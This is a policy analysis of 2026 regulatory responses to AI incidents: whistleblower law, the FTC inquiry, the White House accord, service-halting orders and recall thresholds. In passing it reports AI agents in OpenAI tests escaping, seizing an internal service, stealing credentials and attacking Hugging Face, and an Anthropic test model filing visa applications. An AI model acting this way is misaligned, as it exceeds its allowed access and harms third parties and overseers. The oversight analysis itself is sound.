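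SB 53 protects reports that a developer has violated it, even if the violation caused no harm. Winshell therefore goes too far in writing that the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The confusion probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires harm, but the employee section uses that definition only to determine whose job is covered. The law also requires reasonable cause, not proof, though Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told Winshell that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Rosenberg is right that the size of the possible disaster matters, and an engineer who discovers a flaw often cannot estimate it.

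Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the limits, arguing that if the law protected too many people, more of them could use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate concerns about their trade secrets. There are also security reasons for caution, because a detailed description of how a model escaped could help an attacker. Mistaken reports are also likely, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and an employee from another department could easily mistake a planned test for a real escape.

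These are good reasons to control where the information goes, and SB 53 does that. It protects disclosures only when they go to certain recipients, exempts employee reports from public records requests, and directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before forwarding them. They are much weaker reasons to exclude contractors, since a contractor who writes to the attorney general exposes no more than an employee sending the same letter. Mistaken reports would take up some of the office's time, but it has no duty to investigate and can set aside weak ones.

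New York's RAISE Act leaves whistleblowers to the state's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law applies regardless of the person's job title or the number of casualties involved, and since 2022 it has also covered former employees and individual contractors. If New York's law does not produce many false alarms or leaks from AI companies, California will have little reason to keep its narrower rule.

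## The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the federal voluntary framework

The federal whistleblower bill is one of many AI bills that Congress has not passed. Without a law on frontier AI, the US government has responded to the incidents of 2026 mainly with an older law and a voluntary agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Separately, six companies have signed a safety accord at the White House.

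### The inquiry so far

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC has not said who or what alerted it. The developers' own disclosures in July are the obvious explanation, though the inquiry may have begun before them.

On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the FTC sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). In the latest publicly known step, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the same day the company was presenting its share offering to investors. An FTC spokesperson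 said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

The FTC also plans to request information from METR, which investigated the breach with Redwood Research, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR may hold unpublished records, and a confidentiality agreement does not normally entitle anyone to refuse a federal demand. But developers may show outside evaluators less if they expect an investigator to read the evaluators' notes.

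### What the FTC's tools can reach

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) of the Act also lets the FTC order companies to file written reports, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. It could use the same power to compare how every large developer monitors its agents during tests, but studies based on such orders often take years.

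The FTC's October 2026 demands were civil investigative demands, which it uses to investigate possible violations. It can send them to anyone who may have relevant information.

| Tool | When the FTC can use it | What it can obtain | If the recipient resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6(b) order | At any time, without suspecting a violation | Written reports and answers | The FTC can go to court, and daily penalties are possible |
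| Civil investigative demand | When the recipient may have information about a possible violation | Documents, written answers and testimony | The FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand |
| Administrative case | When it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law | An order to stop the practice | The company can appeal, but pays penalties if it breaks a final order |
| Court injunction | When it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or about to | A judge's order, sometimes within days | The judge can punish the company for contempt |

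To win a deception case, the FTC must show that a company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. This is probably why it asked for marketing materials. Investigators can compare what OpenAI and Anthropic told customers about safety with the companies' incident records.

The FTC can bring an unfairness case without showing that a company made a false statement. It must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Because likely injury counts, the FTC could act on a near miss without waiting until somebody is hurt. In the Hugging Face case, the platform's users could not have avoided an attack by agents from another company's test. Substantial injury to consumers would be harder to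 prove, since the main victim was a business.

Bot Mutiny, citing ABC News, notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But for ordinary unfair or deceptive practices, a company usually pays penalties only if it breaks an earlier FTC order. The maximum penalty is then more than $50,000 per violation. A first case against a developer would more likely end in a settlement that requires better safeguards and regular outside assessments.

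Such settlements can stop a company from using an AI system, but they are slow. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC accused it of wrongly identifying customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020.

The FTC's closest thing to an emergency power is a court injunction, which judges have used to shut down scams within days. But the FTC has to persuade the judge that the company is probably breaking the law, and a company can offer a dangerous model without doing so. If a developer honestly describes a model's known risks at release, and a government test then finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, the developer has not deceived anyone. The FTC could argue that continuing to offer the model is unfair, but the judge would have to weigh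 an uncertain catastrophe against benefits to millions of users. The FTC could not order the model offline while the judge decided.

Other parts of the government can sometimes act faster, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted foreign users of Mythos and Fable in June. But those restrictions did not require Anthropic to make the models safer for anyone else.

### What six companies promised

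President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

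The two-page accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

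On paper, the outside audits go further than California's SB 53. The board committee could also be useful, because directors not responsible for the release schedule might have taken OpenAI employees' warnings more seriously than the company's executives did.

But these reports stay inside the company. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories also had a large part in writing it. Duball, citing Semafor, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a first version before the meeting. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

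A company that ignores the accord therefore faces no direct legal penalty, but it may still face indirect legal risk. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, even when no law required companies to make them. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could bring a similar case. It could do much less about a developer that kept quiet or described its controls vaguely, so the accord would be easier to enforce if the companies published exactly what they had agreed to do.

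### Reports to the federal government

In early October the administration started asking for incident reports as well. Trump had set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, including the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In response, the task force told the whole industry to report incidents to the government immediately and fix the causes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

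Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the four leaders, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

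The demand for immediate notice sets a shorter deadline than California's 15 days, but no statute backs it by defining an incident or penalising companies that fail to report. A company might comply anyway, because the government is an important customer and can create other difficulties for it. But Ferguson's position could make developers less candid, because anyone who reports to the task force is also informing the head of the agency investigating the industry. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation avoids this problem.

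Alerts could instead go to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has described as the industry's main point of contact for testing. Its staff would be better able than most officials to judge whether an escape reveals a new ability. But nothing in the accord's four layers requires a developer to choose CAISI as its evaluator or send it the auditor's findings. CAISI also cannot delay a model's release, so an alarming test result could lead only to advice unless another agency had a legal reason to act.

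### Bills that would create stronger powers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if no one had reported a danger. SB 53 uses the same threshold. The Energy Department would run a testing programme and could require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its model, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million per day.

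Under the bill, developers must take part in the testing programme to deploy a model, but the model does not have to pass the tests. If a model did badly, the department would report the results, but the bill does not explicitly let it block a cooperative developer. Instead, the department would have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, including options for managing superintelligence as drastic as nationalisation. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face breach, so the deployment ban would have given the department little control over it.

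The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A system's capabilities would trigger the restrictions, so the government would not have to show that the system had caused harm or that its developer had been careless. Regulators would not have to wait for an incident, but the bill's reach would depend heavily on the list of traits. As the article's title suggests, critics think the list is broad enough to cover existing products.

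Senate negotiators worked on a third approach, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Developers would be legally required to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (a duty of care), and the federal government could block unsafe models. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to the EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model. It would also override state AI laws.

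None of these proposals had become law by early December. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked Democratic Senator Mark Warner's separate safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

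### Should there be a federal regulator?

Supporters of a federal regulator can point to the gap in the FTC's powers. A specialised agency could test models before release, see classified information about threats, and act on a danger without first proving deception. They can also point to competition, because a developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not, and a voluntary accord cannot remove that pressure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in these "race dynamics" will reduce the risks.

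Trump opposes federal legislation and says it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson says technical progress has made earlier congressional proposals obsolete. Complexity is a weak objection, since CAISI and Britain's AISI already test frontier models. Johnson's objection is stronger, but it applies mainly to writing technical tests into a statute. Congress could instead give an agency a general power and let it update the tests.

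Political misuse is a more serious worry, because an agency that can block a model could favour some companies or punish others. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on Anthropic's executives appears to confirm this. This inquiry is thin evidence of political misuse, because OpenAI received a similar demand for documents. But the FTC is less insulated from the White House than it used to be. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chair now helps lead a presidential task force. A new regulator would therefore need to give written reasons for its orders and defend them quickly in court.

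### Overriding state law

Federal lawmakers have argued since 2025 about whether to override, or "preempt", state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up the Justice Department's task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. That argument hardly applies to SB 53, which does not dictate what a model tells its users. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override one.

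Developers have a reasonable argument for one national rule, because they usually build one model for the whole country. Different state rules also cost small companies more in proportion to their size. But state rules on frontier safety still differ only modestly, since California, New York and Illinois share a template. State rules on chatbots and automated decisions vary more, so they better illustrate the problem.

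The case for overriding state laws depends on what replaces them. The Senate draft paired an override with a federal power to block models, which might have been a good trade for safety, since no state has that power yet. Overriding state laws while relying on the White House accord would replace legal duties to report with voluntary ones.

The effect of a federal override would also depend on its wording. The moratorium proposed in 2025 exempted general laws that do not single out AI. With a similar exemption, an override could end reporting under SB 53 but leave California's lawsuit against OpenAI largely intact. Developers would then have fewer rules to follow in advance but still face unpredictable lawsuits afterwards. Congress could avoid this by setting minimum national requirements for testing and reporting that states could add to, as it has done in parts of environmental law.

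## Orders that took AI systems out of service: ChatGPT, Cruise and Grok

No US agency has clear power to take a dangerous frontier model offline quickly. But authorities have stopped other AI products within days or weeks, mostly under privacy, road safety and internet laws. Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, ten days after a data leak. Later that year, California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits three weeks after a crash. In January 2026, Indonesia blocked the chatbot Grok three days after announcing an investigation.

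### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names and email addresses, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

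On 30 March the Garante's president signed an order that temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of personal data from people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which allows an authority to limit or ban data processing. The president could act alone because the case was urgent, but the order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month, as Il Foglio (2023) reported. The board did so on 8 April. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked users there.

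The leak prompted the investigation, but most of the case was about other problems. The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing kept out children under 13 (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). OpenAI had already fixed the bug behind the leak, and the other problems dated from ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so the Garante could arguably have questioned OpenAI before issuing the order. The best defence of its speed is that Italians, including children, were using the service every day and the order was easy to reverse.

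OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the service could return. OpenAI had to explain how it used data for training, let people object to that use, offer correction or deletion of false information, change its legal basis for training, and ask users their age. The other two conditions required an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

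ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. OpenAI had made changes, but they were limited. The new age check relied on the date of birth a user typed in, and OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people. For the information campaign, the company offered an interview with its chief technology officer and some newspaper space. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand. By then the service was running again, and the Garante had lost much of its leverage.

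In November 2024, 19 months after the order, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and required it to run a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU base in one country generally answers to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland.

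*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the judgment, argues that this reasoning is unpersuasive and that there is a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT was launched. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no other European authority had issued a final decision about that period, but it credits the temporary ban with changing a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

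The judgment also mentions Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Italy might therefore be able to stop ChatGPT again in an emergency, even though Ireland would normally decide on a fine.

### Cruise and the missing footage

On the evening of 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

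Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and showed it video from the car's cameras. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video.

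The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds. Two concern the safety of the cars or their testing, and a third is misrepresentation of safety information. The fourth covers any act or omission that makes testing unreasonably risky, and the DMV applied it to Cruise's silence about the car's second movement. The DMV could probably have suspended the permits for the car's behaviour alone. But if Cruise had told the DMV on 3 October about the whole crash, the DMV might have accepted a narrower measure, such as stopping the cars until Cruise had fixed the software that made them pull over.

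Cruise denied that it had meant to hide anything. A law firm it hired found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, that poor internet connections had interrupted it, and that nobody had pointed out the missing part. The effect on regulators was much the same as if Cruise had hidden it deliberately. Incident reports from AI developers carry a similar risk, because a report can be accurate but incomplete.

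The later penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were also for what Cruise had told officials. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension probably cost Cruise far more, since it never resumed driverless service. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it, although it cited costs and competition.

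### Waymo and a narrower order

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used the same kind of permit more selectively, barring Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways and calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101. On another freeway, a Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of this spread on social media.

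Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. They were near misses, but California's DMV was able to restrict the robotaxi fleet because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. By contrast, Cal OES decided that SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, did not even require OpenAI to report an attack on another company.

The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)), but the cars can still use city streets. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. This was the second halt to its freeway service in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways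 After A Series Of Incidents*). Whatever Waymo fixed after the first halt evidently did not solve the problem with construction zones, so a regulator that lifts a restriction should keep checking.

### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. It complied, including with pictures of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

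Indonesia announced an investigation on 7 January and ordered a temporary block on Grok on 10 January (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines told internet providers to do the same the following week (The Edge Singapore). The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) sees these blocks as a sign that Southeast Asian states are becoming early movers in AI regulation.

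The evidence was unusually simple because officials could see the images on X and did not need xAI's logs or test results to know that Grok had made them. They could also block Grok without the company's help, although users can often get around such blocks with software that makes them appear to be in another country.

Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, once X had promised in writing to obey Indonesian law. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that X had introduced several safeguards, which officials would continue to verify, and that Malaysia had restored access the week before. It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed to these changes, because X was also facing criticism and investigations in many other countries.

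The European Commission opened a formal investigation instead. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is dated 26 January and states that the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission was examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether X had sent the required risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. According to The Paypers, the Commission could order interim measures during the investigation. It had announced no decision by early December.

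The delay is partly because the Commission has to prove that X broke its duty to assess risks, which a horrifying image does not show by itself. But some of the evidence should be easy to check. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service, but that argument is weak given Vergnolle's analysis of how the two are connected. The Commission could at least have decided early whether X had to include Grok in its reports.

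In an earlier case, the Commission investigated X for two years before fining it 120 million euros in late 2025, and X is challenging the fine in court with support from the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If the Grok investigation also takes two years, a decision would come in early 2028.

The EU has banned AI tools that undress people, effective December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. That is a fair criticism of the Commission, but a ban on a specific function should be easier to enforce quickly than a duty to assess risks, because a regulator can test whether a tool performs that function.

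### Why some orders came quickly

| Case | Alert | Power used | Time to action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Press reports of a data leak | Urgent order under the GDPR | 10 days after the leak | Service back after 29 days, with changes; fine annulled |
| Cruise in California | A crash, then the missing footage | Suspension of permits | 22 days after the crash | Driverless service never resumed |
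| Waymo in California | Cars in construction zones and a viral video | Restriction of permits | Unclear from public reports | Freeway rides stopped, city rides continued |
| Grok in Indonesia | Sexualised images on X | Order to block access | 3 days after the investigation was announced | Access back after 22 days, on a written promise |
| Grok in the EU | The same kind of images | Formal investigation | 16 days after Indonesia's block | No decision by early December |

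When a regulator suspends a permit, the company has to stop operating until the regulator is satisfied, whereas without a permit system the company normally carries on while the regulator builds its case. Cruise could not return its driverless cars to the road until it had satisfied the DMV, and asking for a hearing would not have paused the suspension. Italy had no permit to suspend, but its urgent procedure had a similar effect because the order applied at once and OpenAI had to negotiate to restore ChatGPT.

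The authorities also had a harm or near miss that they could describe in a sentence, which made it easier to justify acting before they understood the cause. That description was not always complete, as the Cruise footage shows. Relying on such incidents also favours action on dangers that can be shown in pictures over those described in a technical report.

Finally, someone could switch the product off. OpenAI could block Italian users, internet providers could block Grok, and the police could impound a Cruise car that drove without a permit. The companies also wanted their customers back, which gave them a reason to accept conditions. All of these measures were reversible, so a mistaken order would have interrupted service for some weeks, though that could put a start-up with one product out of business.

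A regulator with the legal power could fairly easily stop a frontier model in one country if the developer offers it through its own website, as with ChatGPT in 2023. Regulators in most places lack that power, since developers generally need no permit to release a model. The EU can order a withdrawal or recall under the AI Act, and one US bill would make federal testing a condition of deployment.

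### Models used only inside the company

An internal model is technically the easiest kind to stop, but people outside the company rarely see its failures. For example, customers and police could not have seen the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face.

Indonesia could block Grok because Indonesians reached it over the internet, but blocking could not stop a developer from testing a model in a San Francisco data centre. Only a government with authority over the company's staff or computers can directly enforce an order to stop such a test, and it would need inspectors or reliable records to know whether the developer had obeyed. The developer would have no customers to win back, so it might lose much less by delaying compliance.

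Regulators have some precedent for intervening in a company's internal work. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The regulator could act because the training used personal data, but a test of a model's hacking ability may use none until the model breaks into someone else's system.

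Robotaxi testing is a closer model for a new law. California requires a permit even for driverless cars that carry no paying passengers, because the tests endanger other people on the road. A similar permit could cover tests of autonomous hacking agents. The regulator would not have to approve each test, just as the DMV does not approve each trip. If an agent escaped, the regulator could issue a narrow order like Waymo's, forbidding tests on any network with a route to the internet but allowing other research to continue.

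Suppose OpenAI had needed such a permit in July 2026, when it restarted its tests two days after discovering that the agents had taken over an internal service. A regulator could have kept the tests suspended until OpenAI explained how the agents got in, but only if OpenAI had reported the takeover immediately. The permit would therefore be of little use without a duty to report near misses.

### Models that anyone can download

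Italy's action against DeepSeek shows that an order against a chatbot service doesn't stop companies from running the underlying model if its weights are public. The Garante (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 it limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that ran the DeepSeek chatbot, which had gained millions of downloads within days. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so an Italian company could run them on its own computers without sending data to China.

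This was a reasonable result for the Garante, which was concerned with what the two companies did with people's data. It would be a poor result if the model itself were dangerous, for example because it could help someone build a biological weapon. An authority could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, ask download sites to remove them and forbid cloud companies to offer the model. These steps would make the model harder for new users to find and stop many businesses from building on it. They would not delete copies people had already saved, and those people could still share them or remove any remaining safeguards.

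Harm from a downloaded model may also be harder to trace than harm from a hosted one. A developer may have logs of conversations with a model it hosts, but it normally has none from downloaded copies. The victim may never learn which model the attacker used. A visible disaster could therefore give regulators a weaker case for an urgent order than the Grok images did.

Regulators would have much more control if they could delay the release of the weights while someone tested the model. But a delay would hold back the benefits of downloadable models, which researchers can examine closely and which hospitals or small companies can use without sending private data to a developer. It would also mean restricting a model based on test results, before it had harmed anyone. If the weights are already public, authorities may do more good by protecting likely targets, for instance by helping software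 makers fix the flaws the model can find.

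## Which alerts should justify which actions

A regulator that delays or recalls a model because of a test result acts before the model has hurt anyone, and the test may be wrong. But waiting for better evidence could be worse. Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a dangerous disease whose treatment is also harmful. Medicine has a simple way to reason about this choice that also suits regulators.

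### Weighing an order against its cost

An order is worth making when the probability that a model is dangerous (p), times the harm the order would avert if it is (L), exceeds the order's cost (C), which means p > C/L. The cost includes the developer's lost sales, the disruption to businesses and hospitals that use the model, and the regulator's own work.

In the medical version, which *The threshold model revisited* attributes to Pauker and Kassirer, a doctor looks for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equally good expected results. That probability depends on the stakes. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, because malaria can kill quickly, doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy.

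Suppose 2 percent of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 160 of them. It would also flag 980 of the 9,800 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous (160 in 1,140). Most alarms would be false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

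Suppose also that a recall costs 500 units, which could be millions of euros, and averts 1,600 units of harm if the model is dangerous. A recall is worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeds 500/1,600, or about 31 percent. After one positive result, a recall would avert 225 units of harm on average, less than its cost. A second, independent test would flag 128 of the 160 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. A model flagged by both tests has a 57 percent chance of being dangerous, and recalling it would avert 906 units of harm on average.

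| Evidence | Probability of danger | Average harm averted by a recall | Worth 500 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 2% | 32 | No |
| One positive result | 14% | 225 | No |
| Two independent positive results | 57% | 906 | Yes |
| Two positive results, the second a copy of the first half the time | 21% | 337 | No |
| One positive result, with 10,000 units of harm at stake | 14% | 1,404 | Yes |

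Nobody has such figures for frontier models, but officials can still use the rule to work out how high the probability would have to be to justify a recall. Two officials who put the probability at 40 and 80 percent can agree on this recall without settling their dispute. They also have to estimate how much harm the recall would avert, rather than how much harm the model could do. If thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, a recall may avert so little harm that it would not be justified even if the danger were certain.

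### Why a question needs less evidence than a recall

An information request can reduce harm only by changing what the regulator does next. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* similarly argues that a medical test is useful only if the result is likely to affect treatment. Doctors therefore use two thresholds, as *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains. They do nothing when the probability of disease is below the test threshold, treat without testing when it is above the treatment threshold, and test when it is in between.

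Suppose that after the first alarm, the regulator can get the data for the second test by requesting it. That test has about a 20 percent chance of also being positive, and a recall would then avert 406 units more than it costs. The request is therefore worth about 80 units on average, even though an immediate recall would still be a mistake. If the request costs 5 units, it is worth making whenever the probability of danger is above about 6 percent, compared with 31 percent for an immediate recall.

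After two positive results, a third test at the same price might still be worthwhile, because a negative result would bring the probability back down to 22 percent and spare the developer a recall. But this assumes that waiting is harmless. If more than about 9 percent of the harm would occur during the delay, the regulator should recall the model at once.

A temporary restriction can be better than either. If switching off one dangerous function causes 100 units of harm but prevents 1,000 if the danger is real, it is justified once the danger is at least 10 percent likely, so the regulator could order it after the first alarm and keep testing. The EU's interim measures do not fit this reasoning well, because they require signs of an infringement even when the evidence of danger is strong.

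### Alerts that share a source, and harm that cannot be undone

The 57 percent figure holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same developer's logs, an error in the logs will distort both results. If the second result always copies the first, the probability stays at 14 percent. If it is a copy half the time and independent otherwise, the probability rises only to 21 percent. In this example, two positive results justify a recall only if the second is a copy less than about 23 percent of the time.

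A regulator should therefore find out where the data behind each alert came from before giving weight to the number of alerts. Three news reports based on one OpenAI blog post are a single piece of evidence. Hugging Face's records of the attack and the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files came from different companies' systems, so together they were much stronger evidence. Shared data can also falsely reassure a regulator, for instance if two evaluators test a version of a model that lacks the right tools.

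When harm is irreversible, the amount at stake is usually larger, so weaker evidence is enough. If the harm in the example were 10,000 units, one positive result would justify the recall. Waiting is also riskier, because a regulator can lift a mistaken recall but cannot bring back people who have died.

This argument can easily be taken too far. If a million units of harm were at stake, a probability of only 0.05 percent would justify a recall, and the regulator would have to recall every untested model in the example. Someone who warns of an irreversible catastrophe should therefore have to explain how this particular model could cause it and what evidence supports this. A recall can also do permanent damage, for example by bankrupting a start-up.

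### Responsive regulation

The rule so far ignores how the developer behaves. The best-known theory of how a regulator should respond to the developer's conduct is the enforcement pyramid, from Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts at the wide base, with conversation and persuasion, and moves up towards tougher sanctions only if that fails. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement.

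The regulator must also be able to move back down the pyramid. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), Braithwaite recommends escalating when a company makes no genuine effort and easing off once it cooperates. The regulator should explain its disapproval and listen to objections throughout. Companies have more reason to cooperate at the base if they can see that the regulator can escalate. But the "big stick" at the top is expensive, as Braithwaite (2005) writes in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*.

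That is a problem for the AI Office, which has too few specialists to credibly threaten many developers with full evaluations. California's problem is that SB 53 gives the state almost no options between reading a report and going to court. The state's case against OpenAI roughly followed the order the theory recommends. The state issued subpoenas first and sued after what it considered stonewalling, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

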